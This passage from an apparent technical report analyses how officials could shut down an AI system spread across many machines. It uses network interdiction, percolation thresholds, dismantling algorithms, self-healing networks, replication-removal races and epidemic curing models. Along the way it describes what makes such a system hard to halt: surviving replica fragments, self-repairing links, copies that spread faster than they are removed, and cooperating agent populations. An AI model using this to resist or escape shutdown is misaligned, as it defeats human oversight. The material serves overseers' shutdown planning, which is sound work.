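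Whether it helps for failures to occur together depends on the plan. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies AI tools that detect network attacks in several steps, and proves a general result about such chains. Failures that tend to occur together make a chain more reliable when every step has to work, because they are concentrated in fewer attempts, but they make a system less reliable when any one part is enough. A shutdown plan may include both situations. Officials should want the hundred separate cuts to succeed or fail together, and the shared lever and its fallback to fail at different times.

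*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example of the second situation, using AI safety methods. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and any one of them is enough, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%.

Backups built by different people may not be independent. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program so that they won't all make the same mistake. When Knight and Leveson tested this idea, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and also found substantial common failure. Two emergency stop programs written by different AI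 models could therefore share a bug.

Li uses the *union bound* to limit the risk of a failed cut without assuming that cuts fail independently. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual chances. If each of a hundred cuts fails at most 0.01% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 1%, however the failures depend on each other. If each fails 1% of the time, the sum is 100% and the bound provides no guarantee. Li also proves that with three or more cuts, the overall risk can't be worked out even from knowing exactly how often each pair fails together. Testing cuts two at a time therefore can't replace a drill of the whole shutdown.

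### Choosing cuts that may fail

Unreliable cuts can also change which links a planner should choose. Cormican and colleagues studied a version of interdiction in which each attempted cut either works completely or does nothing. The planner knows the chances of success beforehand and tries to minimise the average remaining flow.

For example, suppose a data centre has two routes to its users. The main route has a capacity of 10 and consists of two cables, one after the other. The backup route is a single cable with a capacity of 4. The planner can attempt two cuts. If cuts always work, cutting each route once stops all traffic. If each cut works half the time, that plan leaves an average flow of 5 + 2 = 7. Attempting both cuts on the main route leaves that route open only a quarter of the time, for an average flow of 2.5 + 4 = 6.5.

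The second plan is better by the usual measure, average flow, but it can never stop all the traffic. Making one cut on each route stops it all a quarter of the time. Someone who needs to halt an AI system completely should therefore maximise the chance of a complete stop instead of minimising the average flow.

Cormican (1995), in *Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems*, tested the method on a network with 100 nodes and 84 places to cut. With three cuts that each had a 50% chance of working, the best plan differed by only one link from the best plan for cuts that always work. Cormican also tried a shortcut that treats a cut with a 50% chance of success as certain to remove half of the link's capacity. The shortcut gave a flow of 165, close to the true average of 162.5, but Cormican expected the error to grow with the number of cuts.

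Finding the best plan takes a lot of computation because *R* uncertain cuts have 2ᴿ possible outcomes, or about 2 × 10²⁵ for 84 cuts. Janjarassuk and Linderoth (2006), in *Reformulation and Sampling to Solve a Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem*, avoid listing them all by drawing a random sample of outcomes, finding the best plan for that sample, and then checking the plan on new outcomes. They suggest allowing repeated attempts on the same link when the chance of success is low. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (2024) lets the planner specify how the chance of success rises with each extra attempt.

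### Calculating the chance for a whole network

Attempting more cuts than the minimum gives a shutdown more ways to succeed. Suppose three links lead into a router and three lead out, and each cut works 90% of the time. Trying to cut only the three incoming links separates the two sides 73% of the time. Trying to cut all six separates them if all three incoming links or all three outgoing links are cut, which happens 1 − (1 − 0.729)² ≈ 93% of the time.

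This calculation is easy because the two sets share no links. In a general network, the sets overlap and there can be very many of them. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that calculating the exact chance that two points stay connected is *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class of counting problems. Nobody has a fast method for #P-complete problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Provan and Ball proved the same for the chance that a whole network stays connected.

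The chance that random failures split a network into disconnected parts is easier to approximate than to compute exactly. Karger's *A Randomized Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme* gives a fast method. If the chance is large, the method simulates the failures many times and counts how often the network splits. If the chance is small, simulation would take too long, but almost all of the risk then comes from the smallest cuts. All *k* links in a cut fail with probability *p*ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that one link fails, so large cuts rarely fail. Karger proved that there are few enough small cuts for a computer to list them.

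*Network Unreliability in Almost-Linear Time* (Cen, Li and Panigrahi, 2025) gives a method for this kind of estimate that is about as fast as possible, taking little longer than reading the map. It also uses a simple bound, which puts the chance that the network splits between *p*^λ and *n*²*p*^λ, where λ is the size of the minimum cut (unrelated to the failure rate above) and *n* is the number of nodes. The lower bound is the same as the *q*ⁿ calculation, since cutting every link in the minimum cut is one way to split the network. With 20 nodes, a minimum cut of three links and accidental failures of 1%, the chance of a split is between one in a million and one in 2,500. For deliberate cuts that work 99% of the time, the lower bound is 97% and the upper bound is above 100%, so only the lower bound is informative.

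A planner who wants to isolate an AI system needs to separate two particular points in a network, the system and the outside world. *Approximating two-terminal network reliability* (Feng, Fu and Guo, 2026) gives the first fast method for approximating the chance that two points in any network stay connected. It also shows that the chance that they are separated is probably hard to approximate. The two chances add up to 100%, but when the chance of connection is near 100%, an error of 1% in estimating it can be larger than the entire chance of separation.

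This result is useful to planners. If a shutdown plan is likely to succeed, they need to know the small chance that a connection survives, and the new method can estimate it accurately. The hard case is a plan that will almost certainly fail, but planners don't need to know the exact chance that such a plan succeeds.

These methods assume that links fail independently, so even a precise answer may be wrong if one lost password can block half of the cuts. For a few dozen sites, it may be better to simulate the shutdown thousands of times, because a simulation can include events that block many cuts at once.

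## Theory: how much of a large network must be removed before it falls apart

The methods so far need a map of every machine and link, which may not be available for a network of many thousands of machines. *Percolation theory* addresses the rougher question of what fraction of the nodes must disappear before the network stops being one connected whole. This takes much less information to answer, because the fraction depends mostly on how many links each node has, called its *degree*.

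### The percolation threshold

The theory starts from networks whose links join nodes at random. If there are enough links, a large share of the nodes belong to one connected part, the *giant component*, and the rest are in small pieces. Removing nodes shrinks the giant component until, at the *percolation threshold*, only small pieces remain.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues give a simple test for whether a giant component exists in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*. If a randomly chosen link leads to a node with no other links, the path stops there. For a connected part to spread across the whole network, nodes reached this way must have at least two links on average, one that led to the node and one that leads onwards.

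This average is higher than the ordinary mean degree, because a node with ten links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a random link as a node with one. It equals the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree:

κ = ⟨*k*²⟩ / ⟨*k*⟩

A giant component exists if κ is greater than 2.

Now suppose that a fraction *p* of the nodes fail at random. Before the failures, a node at the end of a random link had κ − 1 onward links on average, and each of these leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − *p*. The giant component therefore survives as long as (κ − 1)(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which puts the threshold at

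*p*ᶜ = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

For example, in a large network where every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked and the mean degree is 4, the mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20, so κ is 5 and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. After half the nodes are removed, the giant component still contains about 80% of the remaining nodes. After 70% are removed, it contains about 31% of the remaining nodes, and at 75% there is no giant component. Doubling the mean degree to 8 raises the threshold to 87.5%.

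### Networks with hubs

Some networks have a few *hubs*, nodes with far more links than the rest. Physicists often describe such networks with a *power law*, in which the share of nodes with *k* links is proportional to *k*^−α. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, the usual estimate of α for the Internet was about 2.5. At that value, nodes with ten times as many links are about 300 times rarer, but they make the mean squared degree very large. Cohen and colleagues estimated κ at about 100 for a network of a million nodes, and concluded that more than 99% of the Internet's nodes would have to fail at random before its giant component collapsed.

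The result is very different if someone picks the nodes deliberately. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated both kinds of removal on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between the remaining nodes. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled that distance, and removing about 3%, or fewer than 200 nodes, broke the network apart. A sample of the World Wide Web with 325,729 pages broke apart after they removed the best-connected 6.7%.

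Cohen, Erez and colleagues explain in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that hubs matter so much because removing one removes all its links and lowers κ for the remaining nodes. For α = 2.5, their formula gives a threshold of about 5.6% of nodes, because the best-connected 5.6% hold 38% of all link ends.

They also found that the network becomes slow before it breaks apart. In a well-connected random network, the number of steps between two nodes grows very slowly with the network's size, and is about 6 for 2,500 nodes with a mean degree of 4. Near the threshold, it grows with the square root of the size, so a connected part of 2,500 nodes would need roughly 50 steps. A model split across such machines might become too slow to use while they were all still connected.

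### Errors in the early estimates

Both thresholds that Cohen and colleagues calculated were probably too high. In *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"*, Dorogovtsev and Mendes objected that the calculation for targeted attack treated degrees as continuous quantities instead of whole numbers. The simulations that seemed to confirm the calculation rounded degrees to the nearest whole number, which produced too few nodes with a single link. With α at 2.5, about 75% of nodes have a single link under an exact power law, but only 46% do under the rounded version. Their exact formula gives a threshold of about 2% instead of 5.6%.

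The 99% figure for random failures has a similar problem. Link, LaViolette and colleagues, in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, simulated power-law networks of about a million nodes, also with α = 2.5. Before any failures, only 60% of the nodes belonged to the giant component. After half the nodes had failed, the giant component held about 25% of the surviving nodes, and it vanished when about 90% had failed.

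Much of the difference between 90% and 99% seems to come from how many links the largest hub has. Cohen and colleagues' estimate implies that the largest hub in a network of a million nodes has about 10,000 links. The largest hub in the networks that Link and colleagues built has only about 220, and using that limit in the threshold formula gives 90%.

The threshold is also a poor guide to what happens before it. After losing half its nodes, the power-law network keeps a quarter of the survivors together, while the ordinary random network with a mean degree of 4 keeps 80% of them together, although its threshold is lower. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the power-law network has only about half as many links per node.)

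### Why the Internet's routers have no central hubs

A more basic objection is that real engineers don't connect machines at random. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) examines how companies connect *routers*, the machines that forward traffic. A router can handle only so much traffic, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so operators combine the traffic of many customers before sending it a long way. As a result, the routers with the most links are at the edge of the network, where they collect traffic from customers, while the routers in the core are fast and have few links. Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, had core routers in 11 cities, and none of those routers was a hub.

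Doyle and colleagues then built artificial networks whose nodes had exactly the same degrees but were arranged differently. One had its hubs in the centre, as the power-law models suggest. Another had a core like Abilene's, with its hubs at the edge, and could carry over a hundred times as much traffic. They removed routers from both, always choosing the one whose loss would do the most damage next, and let the remaining routers find new paths. The network with central hubs was fragile. The other was robust, and losing one of its hubs cut off only the customers attached to it.

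Two networks can therefore have the same degrees, and the same κ, but react to an attack in opposite ways. According to Doyle and colleagues, the real Internet is even more robust, because it has several such backbones with spare capacity. They think its real weakness is parts that keep running but misbehave, as when an attacker hijacks the mechanisms that direct traffic. The equivalent for an AI service would be a command sent through its control plane, which doesn't require breaking up the network.

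This objection doesn't directly contradict the 3% figure, because each node on the map that Albert and colleagues used was an *autonomous system*, not a router. An autonomous system is a whole network under one administration, such as an internet provider. Removing one may mean shutting down every router that a large company owns, so 3% is much less useful as an estimate of effort.

### Choosing the best set of nodes

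*Dismantling* means finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves no connected piece larger than a chosen size. Removing the nodes with the most connections first is one way to attempt this, but usually not the best.

Ranking nodes by their individual importance can mislead, because the value of removing one node depends on which others are removed. Suppose that the only route between two data centres passes through two routers, one after the other. Removing either one separates the data centres, so both rank high, but removing the second adds almost nothing. If the routers are instead on two parallel routes, removing either one leaves the data centres connected, so both rank low, even though removing both separates them.

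Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016), in *Network dismantling*, prove that the problem is NP-complete, like interdiction, but they also find a good way to approach it. Their method first removes enough nodes to destroy every loop in the network, which leaves a collection of trees. Trees are easy to break up, because removing one node in every *C* + 1 is always enough to leave pieces of at most *C* nodes.

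For a random network with a mean degree of 3.5, they estimate that the best plan breaks up the network by removing 17.5% of the nodes, whereas removing nodes at random takes 71%. Their method needed 17.8%, and the best earlier method needed 20.2%. On a network of 532,000 Twitter users, their method needed 3.4% and a leading rival needed 5.6%.

They also found that a network typically has a huge number of nearly optimal plans for dismantling it. Nodes with few links are especially easy to replace with others. This could help officials dismantle a network that crosses borders. If a machine is in a country that won't cooperate, there may be another plan that avoids it and takes hardly any more removals.

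In *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling*, Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay (2026) measured how the number of nodes that must be removed rises with the number of links. They simulated random networks of 500 nodes and removed nodes until the largest piece held less than 5% of the nodes. The table compares their results with the threshold from the formula.

| Mean degree | Random removal, from the formula | Random removal, simulated | Best targeted method tested |
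|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 66% | 19% |
| 4 | 75% | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 78% | 33% |
| 6 | 83% | 80% | 39% |

Targeting greatly reduces the number of removals needed at every density, but denser networks still require more. Breaking up a school friendship network with a mean degree of about 8 required removing 43% of it, compared with 58% for a message network with a mean degree of 32.

The benchmark *NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, November 2026) compares 30 dismantling methods on 185 real social, biological, infrastructure and other networks. It counts how many nodes each method removes before the largest remaining piece holds at most 10% of the original network. In the median network, random removal required removing 77% of the nodes. Removing the best-connected nodes first required 20% when they were ranked once at the start, and 16% when they were ranked again after each removal.

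One of the best methods, CoreHD, had to remove only 10.7% of the network. This very simple method repeatedly strips away dead ends, which belong to no loop, and removes the best-connected remaining node. Its median running time was under two seconds.

Methods based on machine learning did not consistently do better. Only one of the twelve finished on all 185 networks, and it had to remove a median of 15.3% of the network. A method that uses a large language model finished on 55% of the networks, with a median running time of 78 minutes. Calculating a good plan is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for anyone who has a map of the network, at least for a target of 10%.

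The method with the fewest removals isn't always the best choice, because some methods leave most of the network connected until near the end. Yang and colleagues also measured how much stayed connected during the removals. Explosive Immunization did best overall by that measure, though it needed slightly more removals, 11.9% in the median network, to reach the target. It might suit a shutdown that officials expect someone to interrupt halfway.

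### Pieces that are still large enough to run

These results measure the point at which a network breaks into pieces, not the point at which an AI system would stop. Much of the research assumes that small pieces don't work. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), for example, treats every group of nodes outside the giant component as useless. This may be reasonable for a power grid, where a group of houses without a power station goes dark, but an AI system can have a complete replica in every piece.

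In their review *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) warn that a network doesn't always have to be connected to do its job. They illustrate this with the video game *Mini Metro*, in which each passenger wants to reach any station of a certain shape, not a particular station. If every shape occurs at least twice on the map, a player can build two separate railways that each serve all their passengers. Similarly, a network running replicas of a model can keep serving users after it splits, because each user needs only one working replica.

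Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016), in *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, replace the usual assumption with a more general one, that a piece works if it has at least *s* nodes. This *s* is the same as the smallest working fragment. They wrote about infrastructure such as power and communications, not AI, but their formula for the sizes of the pieces applies to any large random network. If a fraction *y* of the nodes survives and the mean degree was ⟨*k*⟩, the share of survivors in pieces of exactly *s* nodes is

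(*sy*⟨*k*⟩)^(*s*−1) · e^(−*sy*⟨*k*⟩) / *s*!

Suppose an AI system runs on 10,000 machines that form a random network with a mean degree of 4, and any 16 connected machines can run the model. The next table shows what the formula predicts for this hypothetical network if someone switches off machines at random.

| Switched off at random | Machines left | Pieces that can still run the model |
|---|---|---|
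| 50% | 5,000 | 1, with about 4,000 machines |
| 70% | 3,000 | about 7, the largest with about 940 machines |
| 75% | 2,500 | about 11 |
| 80% | 2,000 | about 5 |
| 85% | 1,500 | about 1 |
| 90% | 1,000 | probably none |

At the percolation threshold, when 75% of machines have been removed, the network has fallen apart, but about 500 machines are still in pieces of 16 or more. These pieces form about eleven systems that can't communicate with one another. Together they could be harder to halt than the original system, since each has to be found and stopped separately. Random removal has to reach about 90% before the chance that any working piece remains falls to about 1 in 60. To be certain without a map of the network, someone would have to switch off 9,985 machines, leaving 15.

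A targeted plan does much better, but only if it aims for pieces too small to run the model. Destroying all the loops in this network would require removing about 21% of the machines, based on interpolating between Braunstein and colleagues' estimates for other densities. Breaking the remaining trees into pieces of at most 100 machines, or 1% of the network, would require removing at most another 1% of the machines. This is a complete success by the standards of the dismantling literature, with a size limit ten times stricter than NetBreaker's. But 100 connected machines can run six copies of the model. The 7,800 machines left could run up to 468 copies, compared with 625 before the shutdown, so the system might lose only a quarter of its capacity.

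To halt the system, every piece must have at most 15 machines. By the same rule for trees, this takes at most one machine in 16 on top of the 21%, for a total of at most about 28%. A planner with a complete map could therefore halt the system by removing about 2,800 machines at once, while a planner without one would need to remove about 9,000 at random. Halting the system takes about 600 more removals than reaching the 1% target, far fewer than the roughly 6,200 added by not having a map.

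Published percentages can also mislead because they refer to a share of the network instead of a number of machines. With a mean degree of 3, the best method that Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay tested needed to remove 19.1% of a 500-node network but only 15.6% of a 4,000-node one. Part of the reason must be that the target in both cases was to leave no connected piece larger than 5% of the network, which allows pieces of 25 nodes in the small network and 200 in the large one. The smallest working fragment of an AI model doesn't grow with the network, so these percentages are less useful for judging what it would take to halt a model on a larger network.

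### What else the pieces need

The example assumes that any 16 machines can load the whole model. If each machine instead holds one fixed shard out of 16, distributed at random, a piece of 16 machines has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing all 16 shards. For a piece of 100 machines, the chance is 97.5%. Fixed shards would therefore make the small pieces harmless, but would hardly help with pieces containing 1% of the machines.

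The machines also need electricity. Di Muro and colleagues studied pairs of networks in which each node depends on a partner in the other, as a power station depends on communications and a communications centre depends on power. A failure in one network can cause failures in the other, which cause more failures in the first. The more connected nodes a group needs to keep working, the less must be removed before the system collapses. On two square grids with randomly chosen partners, removing 51.5% of one grid was enough to collapse the system when a group needed at least three nodes, and 45% was enough when it needed four. Data centres with their own generators would be less exposed to such a cascade.

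Percolation thresholds apply best to networks where each machine has direct contact with only a few others, as in some systems that run on volunteers' computers. They are of little use for the inside of a data centre, where every machine can usually reach every other. If all the machines are directly linked to one another, removing any number of them never splits the rest. If any 16 of them can run the model, even a perfect map doesn't reduce the number that must be removed to stop it, as with the fourteen machines that could each load any stage.

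## Theory: networks that repair themselves and copies that spread again

The calculations so far mostly assume that a network gains no new links or machines during a shutdown. In practice, software can replace lost links, and the system, or somebody who wants to keep it running, can start new copies on other machines. The number of cuts needed to shut the system down then depends on how quickly they happen.

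### How a network repairs itself

Suppose a hub fails, and the 64 machines attached to it had no other links. If one of them becomes the new hub, it needs 63 links and is the obvious next target. If they all link to one another, they need 2,016 links. If they form a chain, a message may take 63 steps. Trehan (2010), in *Algorithms for Self-Healing Networks*, warns that under a careless repair rule, an attacker who removes the right machines can make the number of links one surviving machine has grow in proportion to the size of the network.

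Hayes, Saia and Trehan (2009), in *The Forgiving Graph*, join the survivors in a tree instead. Their method works as follows each time a machine disappears:

1. The neighbours of the lost machine learn of the loss. Each already keeps the addresses of its neighbours' neighbours, so they can contact one another directly.
2. They become the leaves of a balanced binary tree, in which each branching point joins two branches below it to one above. The branching points are not new machines. Each neighbour stands in for at most one of them and opens the links that this point needs.
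3. If the lost machine was part of trees from earlier repairs, those trees fall into pieces. The software merges the pieces two at a time, pairing those of equal size, much as carrying works in binary addition.
4. The machines drop any links that the merged tree doesn't need.

With 64 neighbours the tree has six levels, so a message between any two of them takes at most 12 steps, and no machine has more than three links.

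Hayes and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for any network and any sequence of removals, even if the attacker knows the full map and the repair method. The surviving machines stay connected. Compared with the network that would exist if nothing had been removed, no survivor has more than three times as many links, and no two survivors are more than log *n* times as far apart, where *n* is the number of machines that have ever been in the network. For 10,000 machines, this factor is about 13. No repair method can do much better, because if no machine's links may more than triple, losing the hub of a star-shaped network must increase some distances by at least half that factor.

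*Picking up the Pieces* (Saia and Trehan, 2008) describes an earlier method, DASH, that also keeps a network connected however many machines an attacker removes. DASH adds at most 2 log *n* links to any machine, or about 27 in a network of 10,000.

A network that repairs itself in this way has no percolation threshold as long as machines are removed slowly enough. The random network in the previous section fell apart after losing 75% of its machines, but with repair it would stay connected until only a few were left.

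### Cutting faster than the repair

The guarantee depends on the attacker removing one machine at a time and waiting for each repair to finish. Hayes and colleagues also assume that messages always arrive and that a machine can open a link to any other machine. In practice, opening these links requires an underlying network such as the internet, so an internet provider that blocked new connections could prevent the repair.

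Removing machines simultaneously can stop a model with fewer removals than removing them one at a time. Suppose 100 machines form a ring, each machine stores the addresses of the nearest two machines on either side, and the model needs any 16 connected machines to run. If someone removes one machine, its two neighbours link up and form a ring of 99, so stopping the model one machine at a time takes 85 removals. Removing six evenly spaced pairs of adjacent machines at the same moment stops it with only 12, because the ring splits into six pieces of 14 or 15 machines. The pieces can't reconnect because their machines have no addresses for surviving machines in other pieces.

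The window for such an attack can be short. A repair in the Forgiving Graph takes time proportional to log *d* × log *n*, where *d* is the number of links the lost machine had and *n* is the number of machines. With 8 links and 10,000 machines, this is about 40 message delays, ignoring a constant factor, or roughly four seconds if each message takes a tenth of a second. If a campaign needed a separate court order for each site, the network would finish each repair before the campaign could shut down the next site.

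Removing many machines at once doesn't always work either. *Maintaining a Bounded Degree Expander in Dynamic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Cruciani, 2025) studies a simple protocol in which machines choose their links at random. The network very probably stays well connected even if an attacker replaces up to about *n* divided by a power of log *n* machines in every round. If that power were two, this would be about 57 machines per round in a network of 10,000. The attacker may know everything except the random choices, so someone who could see the current links might do more damage. The result also assumes that new machines keep joining, which officials would try to prevent.

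Repair software can fail as well. Trehan cites an outage in August 2007 that left some 200 million users of the internet telephone service Skype without service for about 48 hours. Skype blamed failures in its "self-healing mechanisms".

Links that change also make maps unreliable. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives an example with four machines, here called P, Q, R and S. In even-numbered seconds, P has a link to Q and R has a link to S. In odd-numbered seconds, P has a link to R and Q has a link to S. An official trying to separate P and Q from R and S who looks at the network in an even-numbered second sees no link to cut, yet a message can still get from P to S in two seconds. Separating the pairs permanently requires cutting both odd-second links, which the official can find only by watching for long enough or learning the schedule.

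### A race between copying and removal

Copying replaces lost machines, while repair only reconnects the survivors. In the simplest model, each running copy of a system produces new copies at an average rate *b*, and officials remove each copy at an average rate *d*, all independently. If *b* is no greater than *d*, the copies will eventually die out. If *b* is greater than *d*, they may still die out by chance, especially if there are only a few.

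Let *x* be the chance that one copy and all its descendants die out. The next event in that copy's history is either its removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or the appearance of a second copy, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). In the second case both copies' lines must die out, which has probability *x*². So

*x* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *x*² · *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The solutions are 1 and *d*/*b*, and when *b* is greater than *d* the correct one is *d*/*b*. Starting from *n* copies, all *n* lines must die out, so the chance is

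(*d*/*b*)ⁿ

With *b* = 1.1 and *d* = 1.0, ten copies die out 39% of the time, while a hundred die out less than 0.01% of the time. The table gives the chance of dying out at other rates.

| New copies per removal (*b*/*d*) | From 1 copy | From 10 copies | From 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99% | 91% | 37% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 1.7% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

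Whether the copies die out is usually settled while there are still few of them. *A lower bound on the performance of dynamic curing policies for epidemics* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2015) gives the standard formula for the chance that *n* copies reach *L* before dying out, (1 − (*d*/*b*)ⁿ) / (1 − (*d*/*b*)ᴸ), where *b* is the rate at which each copy spreads and *d* is the rate at which each is removed. With *b* = 1.1 and *d* = 1.0, ten copies have a 61% chance of reaching a thousand, which is almost exactly their chance of never dying out. If each copy lasts a day on average, growing from ten copies to a hundred takes about three weeks, and most of the chance that they die out by luck disappears in that time.

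A single large sweep can restore the earlier odds. Removing 90 of 100 copies at once raises the chance that they all die out from 0.007% to 39%, and removing 99 raises it to 91%. Otherwise, the surviving copies multiply again, as some botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did after takedowns. So officials need to keep removing copies after a sweep, preferably faster than before.

Even if removal is faster than copying, clearing every copy can take a long time. Suppose there are a thousand copies, each lasting a day on average. If they can't copy themselves, there is an even chance that all of them are gone after about 7 days. Reaching an even chance takes 13 days if each copy produces a new one every two days on average, and about 50 days if each produces an average of 0.9 new copies per day.

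This model assumes that removal effort grows with the number of copies. A team with fixed capacity is in a worse position. If it can remove 100 copies a day and each copy produces a new one every ten days, the number of copies falls when it is below 1,000 and grows when it is above.

### Copies that work together

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this race to AI agents that break into computers and start more agents there. An agent counts as lost if it runs out of computing budget, loses its access or gets shut down. If the agents act independently, the population grows only if each agent succeeds often enough, regardless of the population's size.

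Crawley and Tanaka then let the agents share their discoveries, so that larger groups succeed more often. They assume that an attempt by *N* agents succeeds with probability

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^−β

Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of *N*₀ agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. In the paper's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. The critical population is then about 463. Smaller groups shrink and larger ones grow, even though the individual agents are equally capable in both.

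This would make a shutdown easier in one respect, because a sweep would not have to remove every copy at once. In the example, reducing 1,000 agents to 400 would make the rest decline. Splitting the population could also work without removing any agents. A group of 800 that can communicate grows, but it would shrink if it were split into two groups of 400 that can't communicate with each other. The decline would be slow, since the success rate of a group of 400 is only just below the critical rate.

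Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and don't claim to know whether any current population of agents is near such a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published tests of agents working together on cybersecurity tasks have used at most 16.

Takashita applies a similar model to agents that need permission to start other agents. If each agent asks to start five others, the threshold is an approval rate of one in five. The population dies out on its own below this rate, but above it can keep growing even if the system refuses most requests. A fixed limit on the total number of starts would still stop the growth.

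### Clearing a network one machine at a time

If copies can spread only along existing links, the order in which officials clear the machines matters a lot. A copy can return to a cleared machine through any link to an uncleared one. If officials clear a line of machines from one end to the other, there is only one such link at any time, whereas if they clear every second machine first, nearly every link becomes a route for copies to return.

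The *cutwidth* of a network is the peak number of links between cleared and uncleared machines when officials clear the machines one at a time, in the order that keeps this peak lowest. A line of machines has a cutwidth of 1. In a *complete graph*, where every machine is linked to every other, the order makes no difference. After *k* of *n* machines are clear, *k*(*n* − *k*) links join them to the rest, and this number peaks at about *n*²/4 when half are clear.

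| Network of 10,000 machines | Cutwidth |
|---|---|
| Line | 1 |
| Binary tree | below 14 |
| Square grid | about 100 |
| Any network with at most four links per machine | at most 20,000 |
| Complete graph | 25 million |

Three papers by Drakopoulos and colleagues relate the cutwidth to the effort needed to end an epidemic. In their model, an infected node infects each healthy neighbour at an average rate of 1. A controller has a budget *r*, the total rate at which it can cure nodes, and can move this budget from node to node at will. A cured node can be reinfected. For an AI system, an infected node would be a machine running a copy, and curing it would mean removing the copy.

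*An efficient curing policy for epidemics on graphs* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2014) gives a method that ends an epidemic quickly if the budget is large enough relative to the cutwidth *W*. The controller picks a good order for curing the nodes and puts the whole budget on the first node until it is healthy, then on the second, and so on. If the infection reaches a node outside the plan, the controller cures that node before continuing. If too many such nodes accumulate, it starts again with a new order. The paper proves that in a large network of *n* nodes with at most Δ links each, a budget *r* of at least 4*W* and at least 16Δ log₂ *n* ends the epidemic in an average time of at most 26*n*/*r*.

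On a square grid of 10,000 machines, this requires a budget of about 850. If copying along one link takes an hour on average, officials would need to clear about 850 machines an hour, and by the formula, clearing the whole grid would take at most about 13 days on average. Without copying, the same effort would clear the grid in 12 hours.

Before choosing an order, the controller waits until few links join infected nodes to healthy ones, even if the infection has to spread further first. If every second machine on a line has a copy, for example, copies can spread along nearly every link. Once every machine has one, there are no healthy neighbours left, and the controller can start from one end. This would be hard to accept in a shutdown, because an official would have to let the system spread to machines it had not yet reached.

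In *When is a network epidemic hard to eliminate?* (2015), Drakopoulos and colleagues prove a result in the other direction for networks with a fixed limit on links per node and a cutwidth that grows in proportion to the number of nodes. If the budget is below a certain fraction of the cutwidth, the time needed to end the epidemic can, on average, grow exponentially with the size of the network, whatever order the controller chooses. A budget that grows more slowly than the network (a *sublinear* budget) therefore isn't enough once the network is large.

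To cure the whole network, the controller has to get through a long period in which the infection can spread along many more links than the curing budget can offset. It succeeds only if unusually few new infections occur while it keeps curing nodes. The probability of this shrinks exponentially as the network grows, so the controller has to wait exponentially longer for it.

Cruciani's self-repairing protocol maintains this difficult kind of network, called an *expander*, in which each machine has few links but every large group of machines has many links to the rest. Drakopoulos and colleagues point out that expanders always have a large cutwidth. A network that resists breaking apart is therefore also hard to clear, because the links that keep it connected also let copies return.

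A budget proportional to the number of machines is enough even for these networks. With 10,000 machines and at most four links each, 4*W* is at most 80,000. Officials could then clear every machine eight times in the time it takes to copy the system along one link, which is close to acting everywhere at once.

### When the detector makes mistakes

The clearing method assumes the controller always knows which nodes are infected. Hoffmann and Caramanis (2018) remove this assumption in *The Cost of Uncertainty in Curing Epidemics*. They had in mind malware detectors, which raise an alert when a computer behaves suspiciously and are sometimes wrong.

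They study a complete binary tree, in which each node has one node above it and two below, except at the top and bottom. Its cutwidth is less than log *N* for *N* nodes, so a controller with perfect information needs only a small budget to clear it. But if the controller relies on a test that takes a fixed time and is 99% accurate, a budget of any constant multiple of the cutwidth is too small to clear the tree in polynomial expected time, meaning an average time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *N*. This holds for every strategy, and for any other fixed accuracy below 100%.

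In a tree of a million machines, the cutwidth is below 20, so a budget of ten times the cutwidth is below 200. If nearly all the machines are clear, a test with a 1% error rate produces about 10,000 false alarms, more than officials can act on. Testing the suspects again leaves about 100 false alarms, and a third test leaves about one, but the copies continue to spread during the tests.

The proof follows the last remaining infected nodes:

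1. To keep the infection under control, the controller must keep the number of links between infected and healthy nodes small. In a tree, this means that at least one of the last infected nodes is near the top.
2. From there, the infection can reach the top and go down into any of a huge number of healthy branches. The budget is too small to guard them all, so some have almost no protection.
3. When the infection enters one of these branches, the first few infected nodes produce too few alerts to stand out from the false alarms elsewhere.
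4. By the time the alerts are clear enough, the new outbreak is spreading at least twice as fast as the entire budget can cure it. It then has at least an even chance of infecting as many nodes as the controller was about to finish curing.

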